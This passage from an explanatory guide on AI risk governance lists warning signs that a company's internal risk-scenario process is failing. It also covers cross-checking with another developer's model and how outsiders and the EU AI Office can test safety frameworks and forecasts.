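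The risk function uses a model from another developer, running on Larkfield's own servers so that the scenarios don't leave the company. This is still worth doing because a different model may catch a few errors that Larkfield's own model misses. Spiro looked for signs that human forecasters had begun to copy AI models' errors after the release of ChatGPT and found none, which is somewhat reassuring. But the study was too small to detect a modest effect, and its forecasters were unusually skilled.

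### Signs that the arrangement is failing

A director can check for most of the following signs in an hour or two. Each can have an innocent explanation, so it is a reason to ask questions rather than proof of wrongdoing.

| Sign | Where to look | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Official estimates cluster just below the limit | A list of the past year's estimates | The company kept adding safeguards until each scenario passed |
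| The first and second lines nearly always agree | The sealed estimates | The scenarios were easy, or the evidence was unusually good |
| Many log entries have the same date | The log and the saved drafts | Someone was late with the paperwork |
| Nobody has signed a dissent for a year | Board papers | Staff prefer the anonymous channel |
| A major incident elsewhere led to no new scenario | The library | An existing scenario already covered it |
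| Scenarios only ever become milder | The log | New safeguards made the company safer |

When checking for the last sign, the director should exclude changes that followed a new and tested safeguard. If each remaining change were independent and equally likely to make the scenarios milder or more severe, all ten of ten changes would make them milder only about once in 1,000 times.

Outsiders can do a similar check without seeing any scenarios. They can compare each version of a company's public safety framework with the one before, and count how many changes loosened a threshold or removed a type of attacker and how many tightened a threshold or added one. They can also check whether outside reviews came out before a release or weeks after it.

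The AI Office can also compare a company's forecasts with what happened, because the EU Code requires companies to forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached. A company that predicts 18 months and gets there in six may just have been surprised, but if that happens three times in a row, the same optimism has probably affected its scenarios.
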